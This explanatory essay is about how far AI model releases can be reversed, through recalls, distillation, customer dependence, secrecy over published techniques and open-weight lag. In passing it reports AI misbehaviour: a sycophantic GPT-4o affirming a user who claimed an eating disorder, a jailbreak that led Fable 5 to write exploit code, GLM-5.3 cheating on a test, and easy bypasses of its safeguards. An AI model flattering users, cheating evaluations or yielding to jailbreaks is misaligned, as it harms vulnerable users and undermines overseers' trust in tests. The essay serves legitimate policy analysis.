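People who use a hosted model never receive its weights, so the developer can end their access without asking them to delete anything. OpenAI needed about a day to recall a faulty update in April 2025, and Anthropic needed a few hours to switch off its two best models in June 2026. But a recall cannot undo what people have already learned, built or copied with a model's help, and a developer may not want to recall a model even when it can.

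### How a recall works

A developer can recall a hosted model most completely by closing its endpoint, the network address to which software sends requests. A rollback redirects those requests to an earlier version, so users still have a working product. The developer can also keep the model running but tighten the filters around it or limit it to approved customers. If other companies' cloud services also offer the model, access through them has to change too.

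OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update with a quick patch followed by a slower rollback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had started to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, among other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they seem to have produced a model that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday and monitored it over the weekend. By Sunday the fault was clear. That night, staff reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and that paying users would get it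 later that day.

The episode lasted about five days, and the rollback took only one of them. OpenAI spent most of the rest releasing the update and discovering the problem, so a faster rollback would have helped only a little.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the US government's arrangements for frontier models as a de facto licensing system, run under a framework that the administration had not published. The Center for American Progress traces this system partly to June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, making a "voluntary" framework voluntary in name only.

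Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was for a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. The Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic could not pick out those users, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

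On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its security promises or circumstances changed.

The two sides disagreed about whether the recall was necessary. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code for exploiting one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, reporting that several weaker models could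 identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic was judging its own product, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The government's order gave no details of the danger. Willison quotes remarks by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report behind the order and also thought the requests were defensive. If Anthropic and Moussouris were right, the recall did little for security, because anyone could have done the same work with a model that was still available.

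Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless programming requests, so the tighter filter partly withdrew the model from honest users too. Moussouris warned that a developer cannot remove the ability the technique exploits without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

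Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result of the order an arbitrary licensing system that acted only after release. Rozenshtein points out that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, so it was far from clear that using a hosted model counted as an export. Soon afterwards, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the government intervened at an earlier stage by asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at launch. A developer that starts with a narrow group disappoints fewer users if it later has to withdraw the model.

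### Outputs and discoveries

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that while the flattering version of GPT-4o was live, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked it for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them. A person who really had the disorder could have received the same reply that weekend and would still have remembered it after Monday's rollback. Useful outputs also remain after a withdrawal. A company that used Fable to write part of a payment system in the model's first three days kept the code after the model was withdrawn.

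Knowledge of a vulnerability also remains after the model that found it is withdrawn. Switching Fable off did not delete the Amazon researchers' findings, or anything that less scrupulous users may have found. But the software's owner can make a vulnerability harmless by fixing it before an attacker uses it.

Recalling a model can hurt cyber defenders. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the June order cut off defenders in partner countries. They had to go back to weaker tools, while an attacker who had already found a flaw could go on exploiting it. Withdrawing a model used for cyber defence does harm at once, as it does when a regulator holds back an effective drug.

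Unlike open-weight release, hosting leaves the developer with a record of how the model was used. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. In principle, it could also search those records for vulnerabilities that the model had revealed and warn the software's owners. The developer cannot retrieve an output, but it may be able to find out who received it and limit the damage.

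### Abilities copied by distillation

Distillation can carry part of a hosted model's ability into a model that somebody else controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of running campaigns to distill Claude, the company's family of models, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Accused developer | Exchanges | Main abilities sought |
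|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, using computers and other tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, using tools |

Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which might look like the activity of one heavy user. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for repetitive prompts and shared payment methods across many accounts, and traced them to the companies through network addresses and account data. Banning single accounts achieved little. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed its ordinary customers' requests with the suspicious ones, and replaced any account that Anthropic closed.

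This is fairly good evidence that somebody collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how much the accused companies gained. Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, and a count of exchanges does not measure how much a student model learned from them. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls on the chips they need. Fortune (2026) reported on the dispute over how to distinguish illicit copying from standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models.

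A second accusation followed in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the company had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

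Xian's reply makes it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable, but it does not rule out distillation. It leaves out the three days in June when Fable was first available, and a developer can add another model's outputs near the end of training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. At a hypothetical rate of 50 requests per account per day, a network of 20,000 accounts could have collected 3 million exchanges with Fable between 9 and 12 June, almost as many as Anthropic attributes to Moonshot's entire earlier campaign. Copyright may decide whether Anthropic could sue, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can take the ability back.

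K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. If it acquired abilities from Fable, Anthropic could not remove them by switching Fable off, and neither could Moonshot by deleting its own copy of K3. One company's hosted release can therefore partly become another company's open-weight release, and Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. However, a distiller needs processors, skilled staff and time, and acquires mainly the abilities it thought to ask about, whereas someone who downloads weights gets the whole model immediately.

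### Customers who depend on a model

OpenAI found that withdrawing a popular model can be hard when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in early August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. That Sunday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back.

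In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest on X. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Lai concludes that the forced loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had used the protest's hashtag, so they are weak evidence of how the typical user felt.

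Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the sudden removal "a miss", and *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025) reported that OpenAI would give notice in future. The second attempt was more gradual, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. At the time of the announcement, newer models had more of GPT-4o's warmth, and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Even if ChatGPT had only 100 million users, that would be 100,000 people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some of them started building their own versions.

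This second withdrawal was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the retired models remained available through the API. After the first removal, Willison (2025) had written in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that determined users might switch to other companies' chat services that used the API. Continued API access does no harm when a developer is retiring an old product, but if a model is dangerous, the developer has to end all access to it, including access through its business customers.

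Verbruggen's distinction between function and identity helps explain why some withdrawals hurt more than others. A programmer who lost Fable 5 in June could do much of the same work with Opus 4.8, but someone who regarded GPT-4o as a friend did not accept a more capable model as a replacement. Withdrawals may also make businesses stop trusting the supplier. A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off.

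### Being able to recall a model and choosing to

Before OpenAI released the flattering update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new version. It had no test for flattery, and users' approval was a poor substitute because many people enjoy being flattered. Any developer that relies on customer satisfaction will be slow to notice harmful behavior that customers like.

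Other problems are hidden from the developer altogether, as the contractors' unauthorised use of Mythos was until an outsider alerted Anthropic.

A developer that knows about a problem still has commercial reasons to hesitate to withdraw a model. Anthropic withdrew Fable only after the government ordered it to. It argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by "hundreds of millions of people," and that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It may well have been right about that jailbreak, but a company with so much revenue at stake is badly placed to judge when its own product has become too dangerous.

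Competition also makes a recall less attractive. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If a developer withdraws a model while a competitor still offers the same ability, it loses customers and protects almost nobody. A developer holding back weights faces the same problem when it expects a rival to publish.

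A shared standard for recalls would reduce that difficulty, and Anthropic has begun drafting part of one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. That part would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that somebody is using to devastate power grids, but some of the harm will already have happened by then.

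Public pressure can also reverse a recall. In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it, after users protested. It had removed the model for ordinary product reasons, so the episode does not prove that it would restore a dangerous one. But many users would probably protest just as loudly against a withdrawal on safety grounds, especially if the danger was to other people and the developer could not describe it without helping attackers.

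### How long a hosted release stays reversible

A hosted release is reversible for this purpose if the developer can notice a problem, decide to act and withdraw the model before serious and lasting harm occurs. Most hosted releases meet this condition. If a model has no dangerous ability beyond what people can already get elsewhere, its developer can withdraw it months later without leaving the world much worse off than before the release. More customers will depend on the model by then, so withdrawing it will be more disruptive, but the developer can reduce the disruption by giving notice and offering a replacement.

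The period is much shorter for a model with a new ability that rivals want to copy. The developer can always close the endpoint, but it cannot count on remaining the only one with the ability. If Anthropic's account of MiniMax is accurate, large-scale copying can begin within a day of release. The copier then needs time to train a model on what it has collected, so a recall in the first few days might prevent most of the copying, while one after several months probably would not. Nobody has published good enough evidence of how much ability transfers through distillation to set a more exact limit.

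For some abilities, even a brief release is unsafe. If a single answer could give someone the missing step in making a biological weapon, the harm might become impossible to prevent as soon as that person read it. A filter that stopped 99% of attempts would not be enough. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer might ban that person long before the hundredth attempt, but it would need to be sure of doing so. A developer should therefore treat hosting such a model for the public as irreversible, even though it could switch the model off within hours.

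## Publishing techniques

A developer can give others a capability without releasing a model, by publishing how it trained one. Nobody can make readers forget the technique, and the developer cannot disable it as it could a leaked password. But to use the technique, readers need skilled staff, suitable data and enough computing power to train a model, whereas someone who downloads weights already has a trained model.

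Publishing a technique tends to do harm more slowly than releasing open weights, which gives defenders more time to prepare. But the harm may last longer, because people can apply a better training method to every model they build afterwards, whereas a leaked model matters less once open models match it.

### What each layer gives away

A publication can contain up to four layers of information, each saving a follower a different kind of work. The examples in the table describe an imaginary method that halves the cost of training.

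| Layer | Example | What it saves a follower |
|---|---|---|
| The news that something works | Somebody has halved the cost of training | The risk of paying for a dead end |
| The general idea | The model practises on problems that it sets itself | Most of the search among possible approaches |
| The full recipe | The data, the settings and the order of the stages | Many failed trial runs |
| The code | A program that carries out the recipe | The skilled work of writing and debugging it |

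Announcing that a technique works can be enough to start a rival working on it, even if the announcement doesn't explain how it was done. Suppose a company thinks an untried method has a 10% chance of success, testing it would cost $10 million, and success would be worth $50 million. The expected return is $5 million, which is less than the cost, so the company doesn't test it. If a competitor then announces that it has made such a method work, the company might raise its estimate to 60%. The expected return is now $30 million, so the project is worth starting.

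Skilled readers can also work out details that a general outline omits. In 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project that barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how a group of Pennsylvania physicists held seminars that extrapolated from the report into areas it had left out. By early 1946 they had compiled their notes into a book.

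Less skilled followers gain more from the lower layers, such as code and weights. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication most helps those who could use it but could not have discovered it themselves. A strong laboratory gains most from the insight, since it can write the code itself. A weaker group gains most from the code, or from the weights if it cannot afford a training run. A developer worried about small criminal groups could therefore publish an idea and withhold the code. If it is worried about a rival frontier developer, it might have to keep even the news of its result secret.

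OpenAI tried a partial release in February 2019, when it described its GPT-2 language model but withheld the weights of the larger versions for fear of mass-produced fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that partial secrecy was futile. They showed that withholding the weights would not stop people who could rebuild the model, but a propagandist without that skill would still have had to wait for someone else to publish a version.

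### Attackers and defenders

Publishing a dangerous technique can also help the people who defend against it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The benefit to defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many people would work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it.

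Publishing a software vulnerability usually helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers may find the flaw by themselves, programmers can often fix it within weeks, and automatic updates carry the fix to users. The balance is worse for locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. It is worse still for nuclear weapons, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect against a nuclear attack.

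Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively place much AI research closer to the locks than to the software. AI can exploit social habits such as trusting a familiar voice, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can send out an update that changes those habits. Automatic detection helps only partly. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles that got past a detector were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

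Fake text and speech were the main worries in 2020. Many people now worry more about models that find software vulnerabilities. The balance between helping defenders and helping attackers is probably better for these models, provided that defenders get the technique first and have time to fix what it finds. It is probably worse for some biological techniques, because some viruses have no vaccine. The framework covers only security, so research that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

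Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to set this aside and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That can be bad advice for a developer acting alone, because withholding a technique protects nobody if a rival is certain to publish it. But if every developer publishes because it expects its rivals to, all of them will release techniques that each would have preferred everyone to withhold. The question therefore suits a group that can bind its members, and it supports joint decisions more than restraint by a single developer.

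### Methods for capability and for safety

A method that makes models more capable benefits its inventor even if nobody else hears of it, and publishing it helps other developers whether or not they are careful. A safety method protects the public only where developers use it, so a company that keeps such a method secret leaves its rivals' models more dangerous than they need to be. Developers should therefore publish safety methods by default and think harder before publishing capability methods.

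Some research advances both safety and capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful, including to criminals. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that laboratories may be right to withhold safety work that would speed up capabilities. It also suggests that they may have worse motives, such as keeping the capability gain for themselves or hiding a safety technique they consider too expensive to use. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these motives apart.

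Defensive knowledge can also help attackers directly, because anyone who has a copy of a detector can practise evading it. As a compromise, developers could share such work privately with one another and publish it later, if at all. Physicists tried this just before the Second World War.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, foresaw in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction might make enormously powerful bombs. In such a reaction, each atom that splits releases particles called neutrons, which split further atoms. When he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, the urgent question was whether they released enough neutrons to keep the reaction going.

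Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs Szilard's attempt to keep Germany from learning whether splitting uranium releases neutrons. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the question. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled asking that nothing be published if a chain reaction proved possible. According to Weart, the letter was vaguer and said that Szilard would send a cable if people in New York agreed on any steps. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team reported that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

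Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay their papers because most of his colleagues wanted to. At the end of March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a proper plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

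Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact because he believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. His team also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and strongly doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees backed. An inaccurate American press release had persuaded them that the main result was already public. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report) attributes the refusal to one early American publication, but Weart's evidence from letters and interviews suggests that distrust of the pact was at least as important.

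The Columbia group then gave up and published too. On 22 April the French reported that each split atom released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

A narrower effort in 1940 worked much better. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used to build a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish the measurement. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, abandoned it, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. In June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee published the harmless ones and circulated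 the rest among selected researchers, promising to publish them eventually under their original dates.

By then scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing such work because of the war, so Breit needed only the cooperation of American editors, who handled nearly every important paper. AI has no such gatekeepers because researchers can post papers online themselves, and the nearest equivalent is their employer. Breit's success also shows that it can be worth keeping the details of a method secret after the discovery itself is public. *New report* (2015), from the AI research institute MIRI, judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have mattered little because that project fell far behind for other reasons.

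Withholding a paper did not prevent its later publication. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to print the papers that *Physical Review* had withheld.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people with recorded infections. Both teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, voted unanimously that *Science* and *Nature* should publish the conclusions without the details that would let others make the virus.

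The board had no legal authority over the papers (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but the authors and journals agreed. *Science* set the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked for them (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). Thirty-nine influenza researchers also agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year.

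The agreement to censor the papers did not last. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The next month the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the majority no longer thought the papers would allow misuse in the near term. The mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne, and the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse.

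Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical reason. There was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The countries where H5N1 was circulating had an obvious claim to information about it. An agreement to withhold a technique may therefore need the consent of people who could not have published it themselves but have good reason to want it.

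The Dutch government also claimed a say by requiring Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing in an American journal. He at first planned to publish without one, and CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he could face up to six years in prison. He then applied for a licence and received it. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that a Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court annulled the ruling in 2015, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. American export law largely exempts published material, so the two governments most involved disagreed on whether publication was an export.

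The review also came late, after the experiments were over and the manuscripts written. The United States has since moved towards reviewing dangerous pathogen research before funding it. Epstein notes that these rules apply only to government-funded work. A similar rule for AI would miss most frontier research, because companies pay for it themselves.

### What laboratories withhold now

Frontier developers already restrict what their researchers publish, but mainly for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, citing seven current and former scientists at the company. The scientists said the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

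Google DeepMind still publishes research. At the end of November 2026, its *Publications* page listed 269 items, including recent papers on video models, economic policy and hidden weaknesses that let an attacker steal data from an AI system, but the list cannot show what the company has held back.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside testers of their models publish.

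This secrecy is a poor substitute for a joint decision about which techniques are too dangerous to publish, because a company has much more reason to guard a harmless trick that saves it money than a hazardous finding with no commercial value. But if DeepMind can make its scientists hold back papers to protect its market position, frontier developers could probably enforce an agreement to withhold a few dangerous techniques.

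Critics object that secrecy slows science. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release work like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules. Her company, which makes AI tools for science, benefits from other people's openness, but so do universities and hospitals.

Secrecy also makes developers harder to hold to account. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that publication lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* found that ten companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. Withholding that information would be hard to justify as a safety precaution. An agreement to keep techniques secret could still let companies disclose it, along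 with safety test results and what their models can do.

The objection about power is harder to answer. In *The AI frontier is closing*, Heath (2026) reports from a meeting of researchers who feared that a few closed laboratories were accumulating too much of the field's talent, data and computing power. If those laboratories also decided together which techniques everyone else might learn, they could use safety to justify protecting their lead. Someone with no stake in their profits would need to review the decisions, and the agreement would have to cover very few techniques.

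Experience in biology suggests that a narrow review is possible. Holtcamp cites a screening of 3,444 progress summaries that researchers had sent to the US National Institutes of Health. Only 2.9% raised any initial concern about misuse. AI research may be harder to sort. Biologists can start from a list of dangerous pathogens, but a cheaper training method makes it cheaper to give models any ability, including dangerous ones.

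## How quickly others replicate a withheld model or technique

Withholding a model or technique gains time only until somebody else produces an equivalent. For leading models since 2024, this replication lag has usually been two to ten months, though two estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of four. The value of this delay depends on who has to wait and what defenders do in the meantime.

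### Three ways to estimate the lag

The usual way to measure the lag between closed and open models is to match test scores. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as an open model to when the open model's weights became public. For example, on 4 November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. The lag then grows until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days.

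Combining many tests into one score requires a common scale. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows one from research on school examinations. It treats AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model solves a task with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model therefore has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then compares the new model's ability with that of earlier American models.

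The choice of tests can matter more than the formula. In spring 2026, DeepSeek's own figures put its open-weight V4 Pro level with two-month-old American models, while CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%, but on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the answers may end up in its training data. Models can also cheat during a test, as the Chinese model GLM-5.3 reportedly did (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

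The time open developers took to match an old score does not show how long they will take to match the newest model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, scored 51 on a widely used index, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. Open developers might have needed much more or much less than 3.4 months to gain those nine points.

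Another method is to estimate when a rival could carry out an equally large training run. This shows who has the money and processors to compete, but it can greatly overestimate the lag because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot used about a quarter as many for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. Judged by computation, Moonshot's model still trailed GPT-4 after almost three years, yet it scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of ability, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Equal computation does not guarantee equal ability either. By Epoch AI's more speculative estimates, xAI used over seven times as much computation for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

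A technique may have no score for others to match, so the best available measure is often the date when somebody first publishes or sells an equivalent. That date is easy to check, but the time between the original announcement and that date can misstate how long replication took. The original developer usually has a working version before announcing it, and a rival that replicates the technique may not disclose it.

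Most people may also be unable to run a public equivalent. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after it began offering hosted access, but recommended running them on at least 64 specialised processors (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Models that fit on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A small criminal group may therefore wait much longer than a well-funded rival.

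### The lag in 2026

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives one of the most detailed estimates of the lag for a dangerous ability. AISI tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on breaking into simulated company networks. The table lists its result alongside others.

| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
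|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests, while Epoch AI's general figure widened slightly. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on one index to zero on that date, when Raschka still found a gap of 93 days. Doubleword had warned against relying on a single benchmark, and its average gap across 18 measures had stayed just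 under five months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the gap equals about 4.4 months of their progress. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's, which comes from a quite different method.

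An average lag can hide large differences between abilities. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 overtook leading American models in a ranking of website programming in July 2026. The same month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. A developer that wants to know how long its secret will last therefore needs to know the lag for the ability it is worried about.

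AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so its results cannot show how well a model would do against a company that defends its network. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap is probably a little smaller than the one it measured.

### GPT-2, o1 and Mythos

Two students at Brown University published their replica of GPT-2 in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced the model. OpenAI released the largest version itself in November, 264 days after the announcement. The students had limited funds and worked from OpenAI's description of the method, so the case is a fair measure of how long withheld weights stay exclusive when the method is public and training is cheap.

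OpenAI also withheld its training method for o1, though the preview it launched on 12 September 2024 showed that a model could solve much harder problems if it learned to reason at length before answering. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, with a paper on how it was trained. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at release, which is the interval between those two dates. OpenAI must have had the method working before September, so DeepSeek was more than 130 days behind in the laboratory. But by late January every other developer could read a working training method, so OpenAI's secrecy no longer protected much.

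The Mythos case is more recent and harder to judge. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and gave only selected organisations access to it. Roughly five months later, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks without human help. Z.AI released it in stages in August.

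GLM-5.3 can probably do the same kind of work as Mythos, but less well, which may be enough for many attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, states that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos "have now arrived". It also reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Epoch AI, however, estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months before its August release, when Mythos had not yet appeared.

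### Discovery, distillation, hiring and theft

A rival can reach an equivalent by several routes, and a developer can block some of them much more easily than others.

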